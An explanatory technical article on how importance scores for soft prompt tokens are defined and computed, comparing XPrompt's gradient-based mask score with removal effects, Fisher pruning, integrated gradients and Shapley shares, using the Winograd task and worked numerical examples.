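# Importance scores for soft prompt tokens in language models: how they are computed, compared and read

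## Soft prompts, the Winograd task and three meanings of importance

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before a language model's input to steer the model towards one task, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each vector is called a soft token. People who train soft prompts usually want to know which soft tokens matter, and they commonly give each token a number called an importance score. These scores are often shown as a heatmap, with darker cells for higher scores. *XPROMPT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known heatmap of this kind, for a soft prompt trained on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a system has to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to. The word "importance" is used for at least three different quantities, and a token can score zero on one of them and high on another.

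### How a soft prompt works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector called an embedding. In the largest version of T5, a family of models from Google, an embedding has 4,096 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from other positions. The model computes a query for each position, compares it with a key at each of the others, and takes a weighted average of the values stored there, with more weight where query and key match well. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one logit, a raw score that can be any number, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The gap between two logits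 therefore measures how much more probable one token is than the other under the model.

A text prompt steers the model with vocabulary tokens: an instruction, perhaps some worked examples. Improving one is a search among words, and nobody can change a word by a small amount and see whether the result gets slightly better. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. In their method, prompt tuning, the model first embeds the $n$ input tokens as a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows. On top of it they stack a second matrix $P_e$, with $m$ rows of the same length, and the model processes all $m+n$ rows as if they came from text. Training looks for the $P_e$ that maximises

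$$\log \Pr(Y \mid [P_e; X_e])$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, itself a piece of text. The gradient runs back through the entire model, but the update changes only $P_e$. Five soft tokens for the largest T5 come to 20,480 trainable numbers, against 11 billion weights that stay put.

For the Winograd task, Lester and colleagues initialized some of the rows of $P_e$ with the embeddings of *commonsense*, *pronoun* and *resolution*. Training then adjusts the rows to reduce the loss, and they need not end up at the embedding of any word. Attention works the same way whether or not a row matches a word. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) represents soft tokens as extra rows among the keys and values, so other positions can draw information from them as they would from a word.

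Li and Liang (2021) had published a related method in *Prefix-Tuning* a few months earlier. Their method supplies learned vectors at every layer. The model copies its activations at each prefix position from a trained matrix, then computes as usual at every later position, where it can attend to the prefix. Training the matrix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller matrix through a feedforward network, which they discarded after training.

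In prompt tuning, a soft token is a single vector at the input, and the activations at its position in higher layers depend on that vector and the rest of the input. In prefix tuning, each position has separate learned values at every layer, so anyone who scores or removes a token must first decide whether to treat all its layers together or only one.

Both methods need access to the model's weights. Training computes gradients through the whole network, and using the result requires a way to feed in vectors that don't match any vocabulary entry. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model is limited to text prompts.

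### The Winograd task

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. One pair in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* opens with "Mark told Pete many lies about himself, which Pete included in his book." It continues with either "He should have been more truthful", where *he* is Mark, or "He should have been more skeptical", where *he* is Pete. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know something about lying and being lied to in order to tell who *he* is.

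Winograd schemas were once hard for machines. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on their web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the only contest, held in 2016, drew four entrants, and that the best of them got 58% of the 60 first-round pronoun problems right. Five years later, soft prompts for the largest T5 averaged 95.8% on a version of the task. The schemas are still useful for studying importance scores because changing one word flips the answer, so a claim about which word drives a model's answer can be tested.

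Most soft prompt research uses the version in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of eight language tasks. *SuperGLUE* turns the challenge into a yes/no question about whether a marked pronoun in a text refers to a marked noun. In the *truthful* text above, the marked words are *He* and *Pete*, and the correct label is "false". If *skeptical* replaced *truthful*, the label would be "true". The set has 554 training examples, 104 development examples and 146 test examples.

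The development set is so small that one example changes accuracy by almost a percentage point. A system that always answered "false" would score 63.5% on it, because that is the share of examples labelled "false".

A model that produces text needs the question in text form, and researchers have chosen different forms. Lester and colleagues had T5 write out the referent itself. An example that names only a wrong candidate supplies no correct text to write, so they could train on just 259 of the 554. Ma and colleagues used this template:

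```
[soft tokens] [text] "[pronoun]" refers to "[candidate]" or another word ? [answer]
```

The answer is either the candidate's text or the phrase "another word". For the *truthful* example, the last part reads: "He" refers to "Pete" or another word? The correct output is "another word". This format turns a yes/no task into a choice between two pieces of text, one of which changes from example to example. Any score for the soft tokens explains a preference between those two outputs under that wording of the task.

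### What a score has to specify

An attribution score is a number assigned to one input token for its contribution to a chosen output quantity. Before computing it, researchers have to choose the output quantity, which tokens to score, what counts as a token's absence, and whether the score describes one example or a whole dataset.

The output quantity is the target. In the Mark and Pete example, it could be the loss on the correct answer, the log-probability of "another word", or the amount by which the logit for *another* exceeds the logit for *Pete*. The choice of target can easily change a soft token's score. For example, a token that raises both logits by the same large amount has a large effect on each logit but none on their difference.

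Importance scores can cover only the soft tokens, or also the words of the text and the template. A map of only the soft tokens leaves out *truthful*, so it cannot show whether that word settled the answer. The soft prompt is also identical for both sentences of a schema pair, so it cannot by itself explain two different answers, though it may well be what makes the model attend to the decisive word.

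Measuring the effect of removing a soft token requires a baseline, meaning something to put in its place. A researcher can replace the token with a row of zeros, the average embedding of the vocabulary, or the vector it held before training. They can also delete the row, but this shortens the sequence and shifts every later token by one place. None of these is the natural choice, because a soft token doesn't correspond to a word.

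Researchers who average a soft token's effects over a dataset must also decide whether to keep the signs. Suppose a token lowers the loss on half of the sentences and raises it equally on the other half. Its score is zero if they average the signed effects, but it can rank among the strongest tokens in the prompt if they average the absolute values.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) turns choices of this kind into a checklist of five entries: the model score being explained, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the features eligible for credit. The list is longer for generated text because a generative model writes one token at a time and each token becomes input for the next, so the same word is first an output and then a possible cause. In Nguyen's example, a user asks a model to translate "The dog is black" into French,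 and it writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for *noir*, most of it goes to "Le chien est", since those words make the next one predictable. If only the request can receive credit, *black* receives the most. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from the first result that the request hardly mattered.

To measure how much this changes, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 questions from a public question set, in at most 16 tokens each. OLMoE is an openly available mixture-of-experts model, which means a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. Nguyen computed the scores with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the target along a straight line from a baseline to the real input. The target was the logit of each token the model produced, and the baseline was all zeros. On average, the model's own earlier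 output received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template 36%. Much of that 36% went to the marker that opens the sequence, which is an attention sink, a position that draws much attention while carrying little content.

Nguyen then held the generated text fixed, so that it could no longer receive credit, and ranked the prompt tokens again. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Their top-five lists had an overlap of 0.56, or slightly under three tokens out of five.

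The order changed because the two runs measured the prompt tokens against different backgrounds. In the first run, the generated words were scaled up from zero together with the prompt, while in the second they stayed at full strength along the whole path. Hiding some scores in a table cannot reorder the ones that remain. The choice between the two methods is therefore mainly about what to hold fixed, and less about which tokens to show in the heatmap.

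Changing the target reordered the prompt tokens at least as much:

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text eligible, or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit, or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Logit, or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability, or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The bottom row looks odd because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At any single point, their slopes differ only by a common factor, the probability itself, which doesn't change the ranking. But that factor changes along the path from the baseline, so the two sums weight parts of the path differently and can produce different rankings.

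Nguyen used ordinary text prompts, one attribution method and short factual answers, so the figures do not apply directly to soft prompts, but the same problem arises. In the Winograd template, for example, the model settles on the answer "another word" when it generates *another*, and *word* then follows almost automatically. A target that covers the whole phrase combines the token that settles the answer with one that follows from it. If the method can assign credit to generated text, it will assign most of the credit for *word* to *another*.

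### Sensitivity, removal effect and share

Even after a researcher has settled all of this, "How much does soft token $i$ matter?" can still mean three things. Each soft token $i$ has a mask variable $\gamma_i$ that multiplies its vector and is 1 when the token is kept and 0 when it is removed. The target is then a function $f$ of these mask variables.

- *Sensitivity* is the slope $\partial f/\partial\gamma_i$ with every multiplier at 1: how fast the target changes when the token becomes very slightly weaker or stronger.
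- The *removal effect* is the drop in $f$ when $\gamma_i$ goes from 1 to 0 and the other tokens stay.
- A *share* is the token's part of the total difference between the full prompt and the baseline, after some rule has divided that difference among all the tokens.

A prompt with two soft tokens is enough to pull them apart. Let the target be the margin of the right answer's logit over the wrong one's, and let it depend on the tokens like this:

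$$f(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)=4\cdot\min(1,\ \gamma_1+\gamma_2)$$

Either token alone gives the full margin of 4. With both in place, $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=2$ and the cap holds $f$ at 4. Weakening one token to 0.99 reduces the sum to 1.99, but $f$ stays at 4, so the slope is 0. Removing that token reduces the sum to 1, which still gives 4, so the removal effect is also 0. Removing both reduces the margin from 4 to 0. Since the two tokens have identical roles, dividing this difference equally gives each 2.

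| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share (equal division) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All of these numbers are correct. The removal effect is the right score for an engineer who wants to drop one token and keep the other. It is 0 for both tokens, so either can go. But dropping both loses the whole margin, because a removal effect holds only for the prompt it was measured on. Once token 2 is gone, the removal effect of token 1 rises from 0 to 4.

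Shares avoid that problem, but the requirement that they add up to 4 does not determine them uniquely. If we add the tokens one at a time and credit each with the gain it brings, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. Only averaging over both orders gives 2 and 2. Shares also depend heavily on the baseline. If the stand-in for each token does half of the token's job, the baseline is $f(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=4$. The total difference is then zero, so equal division gives each token a share of zero.

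There is some reason to think this kind of duplication is likely in a real soft prompt. Lester and colleagues found that the largest T5 did well even with a single soft token, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* notes that it reached the same benchmark score with 5 as with 150. If one vector can carry most of the information needed for the task, many of the vectors in a long prompt could be redundant. This evidence is indirect, however, because each prompt length had its own training run. A prompt of 150 vectors may have learned to divide the task among all of them rather than hold many copies of the same information.

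Shares may also fail to add up in practice. In theory, Integrated Gradients scores sum to the total difference, a property called completeness. On OLMoE, Nguyen found a median gap of 121% of the total when approximating the path with 50 steps, and 47% with 200. The router was the main cause. As the input moves along the path, the router switches sub-networks and the output jumps. The method adds up slopes, so it misses these jumps. When Nguyen made the router repeat the selection it had made for the real input, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%. Some of the differences between rankings in the earlier comparisons may therefore be numerical error. Even so, the rankings did better than random orderings on 91% of targets when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked tokens first, so scores that are inaccurate as shares can still rank tokens usefully.

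Ma and colleagues define the importance score in their Winograd heatmap as a sensitivity, the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to a token's mask variable. They take a low score to mean that a soft token contributes little or does harm. Both tokens in the two-token prompt would get the lowest possible score, even though together they produce the entire margin.

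## Gradient scores: the slope at a point and the average along a path

Every gradient score starts with a researcher running the model on one example, computing the loss, and backpropagating through the layers, as in training. For soft token $i$ with vector $p_i$, this gives a gradient $g_i$ with one number for each coordinate of $p_i$. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. In T5-XL, the 3-billion-weight model that Ma and colleagues used for most of their analyses, a soft token has 2,048 coordinates. A heatmap shows one number per token, and the scores differ in how they reduce the gradient's 2,048 numbers to one.

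### Gradient norm and gradient-times-input

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, $\|g_i\|=\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$. It is the highest rate at which the loss can change when the token moves a small distance in any direction. The formula does not include the token's own vector.

Gradient-times-input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the token and adds up the products:

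$$p_i\cdot g_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this product by analogy with linear models, where practitioners examine each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

The product can be zero when the gradient norm is not. For example, a token $(3,0)$ with gradient $(0,2)$ has a gradient norm of 2 but a product of $3\cdot 0+0\cdot 2=0$. Making this token slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the loss to first order, but moving it along the second axis changes the loss at a rate of 2 per unit of distance. The norm is better for judging how much the loss could change if this token were trained further. The product measures the effect of scaling the token as it stands, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a token matters.

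Gradient-times-input also estimates how removing a token would change the loss, and it takes little compute. If the loss changed linearly with the token's strength, shrinking the token to a vector of zeros would change the loss by exactly $-p_i\cdot g_i$. A positive product therefore suggests that the loss would fall without the token, and a negative product suggests that it would rise. In *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) start from this estimate to score the learned vectors that steer an image model. They discard the sign, average the size of the product over the dataset, and keep the vectors that score highest.

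### The mask score behind the XPrompt heatmap

Ma and colleagues arrive at the same product by another route. They write each soft token as $\hat p_i=\gamma_i p_i$, where the mask variable $\gamma_i$ is 1 or 0, and then differentiate as if $\gamma_i$ could take any value in between. By the chain rule, the slope at $\gamma_i=1$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat p_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial\hat p_{ij}}{\partial\gamma_i}=\sum_j g_{ij}\,p_{ij}=p_i\cdot g_i$$

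The importance score is the average absolute value of this slope over the training examples $x$:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,p_i\cdot g_i(x)\,\big|$$

The main advantage of the slope at a point is that it takes little compute to calculate. One forward and one backward pass per example give the slopes of all soft tokens, so the 554 Winograd training examples need 554 of each. Measuring the removal effect of each of 20 soft tokens would take 21 forward passes per example, or 11,634 in total.

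The formula comes from work on attention heads, the attention computations that run side by side within a layer. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask variable and averaged the absolute slope of the loss with respect to that variable over examples. They call the absolute value "crucial" for keeping slopes with opposite signs from cancelling out. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads first, they could drop up to 20% of the heads in an English–French translation model, and 40% in the language model BERT, without a noticeable loss of performance. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

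Ma and colleagues also cut each soft token into 16 equal pieces, each with 128 coordinates in T5-XL, and give each piece its own mask variable. The slope for a piece is the dot product of that piece with its part of the gradient, and on each example the 16 slopes add up to the token's slope. The pieces' scores don't add up to the token's score, because scoring takes the absolute value of each slope before averaging over examples.

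For example, let $p=(0.5,\,-1,\,2)$ be a soft token with three coordinates, each treated as a piece. The gradient is $(0.4,\,0.1,\,-0.2)$ on example A and $(-0.4,\,-0.1,\,0.2)$ on example B.

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Whole token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on example A | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Slope on example B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (mean absolute value) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

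The token scores 0.3, but its pieces' scores add up to 0.7. On example A, piece 1 pushes the loss up by 0.2 while the other two together push it down by 0.5, and the token's slope reflects only the net effect. A token's score can never exceed the sum of its pieces' scores, and it is lower whenever the pieces push the loss in opposite directions. A pale token in the heatmap can therefore have dark pieces. XPrompt prunes whole tokens before pieces, so it can remove a token whose pieces cancel out without considering those pieces individually.

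Batching can cause the same kind of cancellation, because standard training code averages the loss over a batch before computing the gradient. If examples A and B share a batch, their gradients cancel, and the score drops from 0.3 to 0. With 16 independent examples in a batch, the part of the slope that varies between examples shrinks by a factor of about four, while any part common to all of them does not shrink. So scores computed from batches can rank tokens differently from scores computed one example at a time.

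In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) report a related problem in image networks. They averaged gradients over batches and compared two scores for a group of weights, the square of the summed products and the sum of the squared products. In the three-coordinate example, these are 0.09 and 0.21. A single mask for the group gives the square of the sum, which for large groups had a very low correlation with the measured effect of removal. They attribute this to average gradients tending to zero once training has converged. A soft token in T5-XL has 2,048 numbers under one mask, so a batch-averaged version of the XPrompt score may also be unreliable.

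### Whether a low score marks a harmful token

Ma and colleagues say low-scoring soft tokens are most likely negative, meaning that they hurt performance. On the Winograd task, they found that most soft tokens scored low and only a few scored high, which they count as further evidence that negative tokens exist. The formula doesn't support this reading of low scores, for two reasons.

The absolute value discards the sign. A token that pushes the loss up with a slope of 0.3 on every example gets the same score as a token that pushes it down with a slope of 0.3 on every example. In fact, a token that did steady harm would tend to score high. The size of an average can never exceed the average of the sizes, so

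$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\,p_i\cdot g_i(x)\,]\,\big|\le I_i$$

A low score therefore limits the average harm as tightly as the average help, at least as far as slopes can measure them. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the limit on help for attention heads, where, to a first approximation, masking a set of heads cannot raise the loss by more than the sum of their scores. The same inequality implies that masking them cannot lower the loss by more than that sum.

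Earlier researchers dropped the sign on purpose. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, compare ranking components by the signed change in loss after removal with ranking them by the absolute change, and found that the absolute ranking gave better accuracy. The signed ranking favours removing components that do harm, while the absolute ranking keeps any component whose removal would change the loss a lot. Kim and colleagues likewise aim to keep the loss close to its original value, so a soft token that does a lot of damage counts as important.

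Some components do seem to be harmful. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 self-attention heads in their translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. Recording the sign of each change distinguished these four heads from the four whose removal reduced quality, which an average of absolute slopes cannot do.

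Keeping the sign would not have solved the problem, because training removes the information that the sign would carry. A soft token is the same vector for every example, so its average signed slope is the dot product of $p_i$ with the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\,p_i\cdot g_i(x)\,]=p_i\cdot\mathbb{E}_x[\,g_i(x)\,]$$

Training adjusts $p_i$ until the average gradient is close to zero, so the signed average is close to zero for every soft token, whatever the token does for the task. Molchanov and colleagues pointed this out for image networks in the 2016 paper. They also showed that if the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\,\sigma$. The average absolute value therefore ranks components by how much their slope varies from one example to the next.

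In the worked example above, making the token slightly stronger would lower the loss on one sentence and raise it on the other. By the same reasoning, a dark row in XPrompt's heatmap belongs to a soft token for which this change would lower the loss on some Winograd sentences and raise it on others. A pale row belongs to a token for which it would have little effect on most of the sentences. Extending this reasoning from image networks to soft prompts is an inference from the formula, but it assumes only that training came close to a minimum.

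Ma and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.3 and kept the checkpoint that did best on the development set. That checkpoint need not be a minimum of the training loss, so some average slope probably remained. But if training had not converged, a positive average slope mainly shows that further training would have weakened the token.

They also used weight decay, which pulls vectors towards zero. If it acts as a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|p_i\|^2$ on the loss, training stops where the average gradient equals $-\lambda p_i$, so the average signed slope is $-\lambda\|p_i\|^2$. This slope is negative for every token, which makes each one look slightly helpful, and its size depends only on the vector's length.

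All of this applies to the training examples. The average slope on new sentences need not be zero, and a soft token that fits quirks of the training set could well do harm there. Someone looking for harmful tokens could keep the sign of the slope and compute it on held-out examples, or remove each token and measure the change directly. Ma and colleagues report higher accuracy after removing low-scoring tokens and retraining the rest, but that result depends on the retraining as well as on the score.

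### Variation as an estimate of removal cost

There is a good reply on behalf of the score. Variation across examples sounds like a poor substitute for importance, but under certain assumptions it estimates what removal costs. The idea goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990. Removing soft token $i$ changes the average loss by approximately

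$$-\bar s_i+\tfrac12 H_{ii}$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average slope with respect to $\gamma_i$ and $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the average loss. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature remains. If the loss sits in a steep valley as a function of the token's strength, removing the token is expensive.

Computing curvatures is slow in a large model. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, replace them with squared slopes, which come out of ordinary backpropagation:

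$$H_{ii}\approx\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_i(x)^2\big],\qquad \text{removal cost}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_i(x)^2\big]$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the slope on a single example. The soft token in the worked example has slopes of −0.3 and 0.3, so the estimated increase in loss from removing it is $\tfrac12\cdot 0.09=0.045$.

The replacement works because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. If $Q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the second derivative of $-\log Q$ is

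$$\left(\frac{Q'}{Q}\right)^2-\frac{Q''}{Q}$$

The first term is the squared slope. The second averages to zero if each answer occurs as often as the model predicts. In that case, averaging $Q''/Q$ over the answers is the same as summing $Q''$ over all possible answers, which gives 0 because the answers' probabilities always sum to 1. The average squared slope is called the Fisher information, which gives Fisher pruning its name.

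Experiments on image models support the reply. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) report a rank correlation above 93% between their slope-based scores and the measured squared change in loss after removal. Theis and colleagues found that Fisher pruning, without an extra term for the amount of computation, did about as well as the earlier criterion based on absolute values. For a soft prompt, though, several of the assumptions seem doubtful.

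One is that the model's probabilities match how often answers occur. A prompt trained for 100 epochs on 554 examples may fit many of them almost perfectly, and this changes what the score measures. Suppose the model chooses between just two answers, and let $m$ be the margin, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_i}=-(1-P)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\gamma_i}$$

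An example with $P=0.5$ enters the average with a weight of 0.5, and one with $P=0.99$ enters with a weight of 0.01. For the same effect on the margin, the first counts fifty times as much. A heatmap of loss slopes therefore mostly reflects the examples where the trained model still gives the right answer a low probability, and these could be a small minority of the dataset. The loss function causes this weighting with or without soft prompts, and a researcher can avoid it by computing the slope of the margin instead.

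Theis and colleagues also give a derivation that doesn't require the model's probabilities to match the answers. It measures the effect of removing a component by the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after. That distance is zero when every component is in place and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero regardless of how well the model is trained. The average squared slope of the loss estimates the distance's curvature, although the final formula uses the recorded answers where the theory requires answers drawn from the model. This version estimates how much removal changes the output, for better or worse.

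Removal also takes $\gamma_i$ all the way from 1 to 0, while a slope or a curvature describes only the neighbourhood of 1. This is a particular problem in T5, which rescales every vector to a standard size before each attention step. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design in the Llama models. After rescaling, a soft token is identical at half strength and at full strength, so other positions receive the same information from it in the first layer. The slope with respect to $\gamma_i$ therefore leaves out everything the soft token passes to other positions in that layer. It covers only effects that travel through the token's own position into later layers, where other information has mixed with the original vector and that vector's length matters again. Setting $\gamma_i$ to 0 removes both kinds of effect.

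The formula also assumes that tokens are removed one at a time. It uses each token's own curvature and ignores how tokens interact, so it can't estimate the effect of removing a pair of duplicates like those in the two-token prompt, where every slope is zero but the pair accounts for the whole margin.

XPrompt averages absolute slopes, while the removal estimate uses squared slopes, and the two can rank tokens differently. Suppose token A has a slope of 0.3 or −0.3 on every example, while token B has a slope of 2 or −2 on one example in ten and 0 on the rest. The average absolute slope is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so XPrompt ranks A first. The removal estimate is 0.045 for A and 0.2 for B, which puts B first. A soft token that matters for only a few kinds of Winograd sentence would have slopes like token B's, and XPrompt would rank it too low.

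If these assumptions hold well enough, they support half of Ma and colleagues' reading, that a low-scoring soft token contributes little and can be removed with little increase in the loss. They contradict the other half, because they make the score a measure of how much removing a token raises the training loss, and an average of squares is never negative. Under these assumptions, removing a soft token can therefore never improve the training loss. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues similarly criticized *Optimal Brain Damage* for assuming that removing a neuron can only raise the loss, when real networks contain neurons whose removal lowers it. They instead estimated the squared change in loss, which is the same for an increase and a decrease of equal size. This gives a usable pruning score but doesn't identify harmful neurons.

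### Integrated gradients

The slope at the trained prompt doesn't capture how the output changes between that point and a token's removal. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is 0, so gradient-times-input gives $x$ no credit, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0.

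Their solution, integrated gradients, is to average the slope along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. Let $p$ now stand for the full soft prompt and $b$ for a baseline prompt of the same shape. For a target $F$, with the text of the example held fixed, the score of soft token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_j (p_{ij}-b_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(p-b)\big)}{\partial p_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

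As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the prompt moves in a straight line from $b$ to $p$, with all its tokens moving together. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in $f$.

With a baseline of zeros, the formula becomes simpler in terms of mask variables:

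$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\gamma_i}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

This is the mask slope averaged along the path as all the soft tokens fade in together. Ma and colleagues use the slope at the end of that path, $\alpha=1$.

Averaging the slope along a path changes the scores for the two-token prompt, whose margin was $f=4\cdot\min(1,\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$. On the path $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=\alpha$, the sum is $2\alpha$, which reaches the cap at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Each token has a slope of 4 before that point and 0 after it, so its average slope is 2. Integrated gradients therefore divides the margin of 4 equally between the tokens, whereas the slope at the end of the path and the removal effect were both 0 for each token.

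The shares of 2 and 2 add up to the full margin of 4, as completeness requires:

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=F(p)-F(b)$$

Completeness holds because the terms inside the integrals, summed over all tokens, equal the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change in $F$. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of attribution scores their meaning. If the target is the logit margin, a score of 2 contributes 2 logits to the total change in the margin, and a negative score reduces that total. An XPrompt score of 0.3 can't be read this way because XPrompt scores don't add up to a known total change.

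Integrated gradients also avoids the problem of slopes averaging to zero at the trained optimum. Most of the slopes it averages are taken at prompts between the baseline and the trained prompt. Training never optimized these intermediate prompts, so the average slope along the path doesn't have to be zero. When the target is the loss, the signed scores, averaged over the training set, add up to the average loss with the trained prompt minus the average loss with the baseline.

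Researchers approximate the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true total, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the sum every time, and the large gaps Nguyen found on OLMoE support that advice.

A negative share still doesn't prove that a soft token is harmful. Consider a prompt in which token 1 helps only if token 2 is nearly at full strength:

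$$f(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)=\gamma_1(4\gamma_2-3)$$

With both tokens in place, the margin is 1. Removing token 1 lowers it to 0, so the token is useful. Along the path, however, the slope for token 1 is $4\alpha-3$, which is negative until $\alpha=\tfrac34$ and averages −1. Token 2 scores 2, so the two scores correctly sum to 1. Integrated gradients gives token 1 a negative score because the token lowers the margin in weakened prompts that nobody would use.

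Other complete methods divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averaging over several paths can also treat them alike. The Shapley method, which comes from cost-sharing in economics, averages over orders, as in the calculation that gave the two-token prompt its shares of 2 and 2. Integrated gradients gives the same shares there, but the two methods differ on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley method gives each input ½, since changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. For 20 soft tokens, an exact Shapley calculation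 has to cover $2^{20}$ combinations, or over a million, for every example.

Jantsch and colleagues compared the three gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary text prompts, and their results help show whether the extra computation produces better rankings in a language model. They first replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token, which should fall sharply if the ranking is good. They then kept only the highest-ranked tokens, which should preserve the probability. The totals below are the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

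| Ranking | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Of the three scores, integrated gradients did best on every dataset, though Jantsch and colleagues' own method beat it each time. Gradient-times-input was barely better than chance on two of the three datasets. This is a poor result because the score is meant to estimate the effect of replacing a token with zeros, and the test replaced groups of tokens with zeros. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to soft tokens, but XPrompt's score uses the same product of gradient and input.

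### Baselines for a soft token

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal. For images, a black picture works. A soft token has three plausible baselines, and the score means something different with each.

Suppose the target is the sum of all the soft tokens' coordinates. Integrated gradients then scores each token by the sum of its coordinates minus the sum of its baseline's coordinates. Token A started training at $(2,0)$ and ended at $(2,1)$. Token B started at $(-1,0)$ and ended at $(1,1)$. The mean embedding of the vocabulary is $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

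| Baseline | Question it answers | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | What does the vector contribute compared with an empty one? | 3 | 2 |
| Initial word embedding | What did training add? | 1 | 3 |
| Mean embedding | What does it contribute beyond a generic word? | 2 | 1 |

Token A ranks first when the baseline is the zero vector or the mean embedding, and token B ranks first when it is the initial embedding. In this simple target, the mean embedding lowers every token's score by the same amount, so it can't change the order, though it can in a real model.

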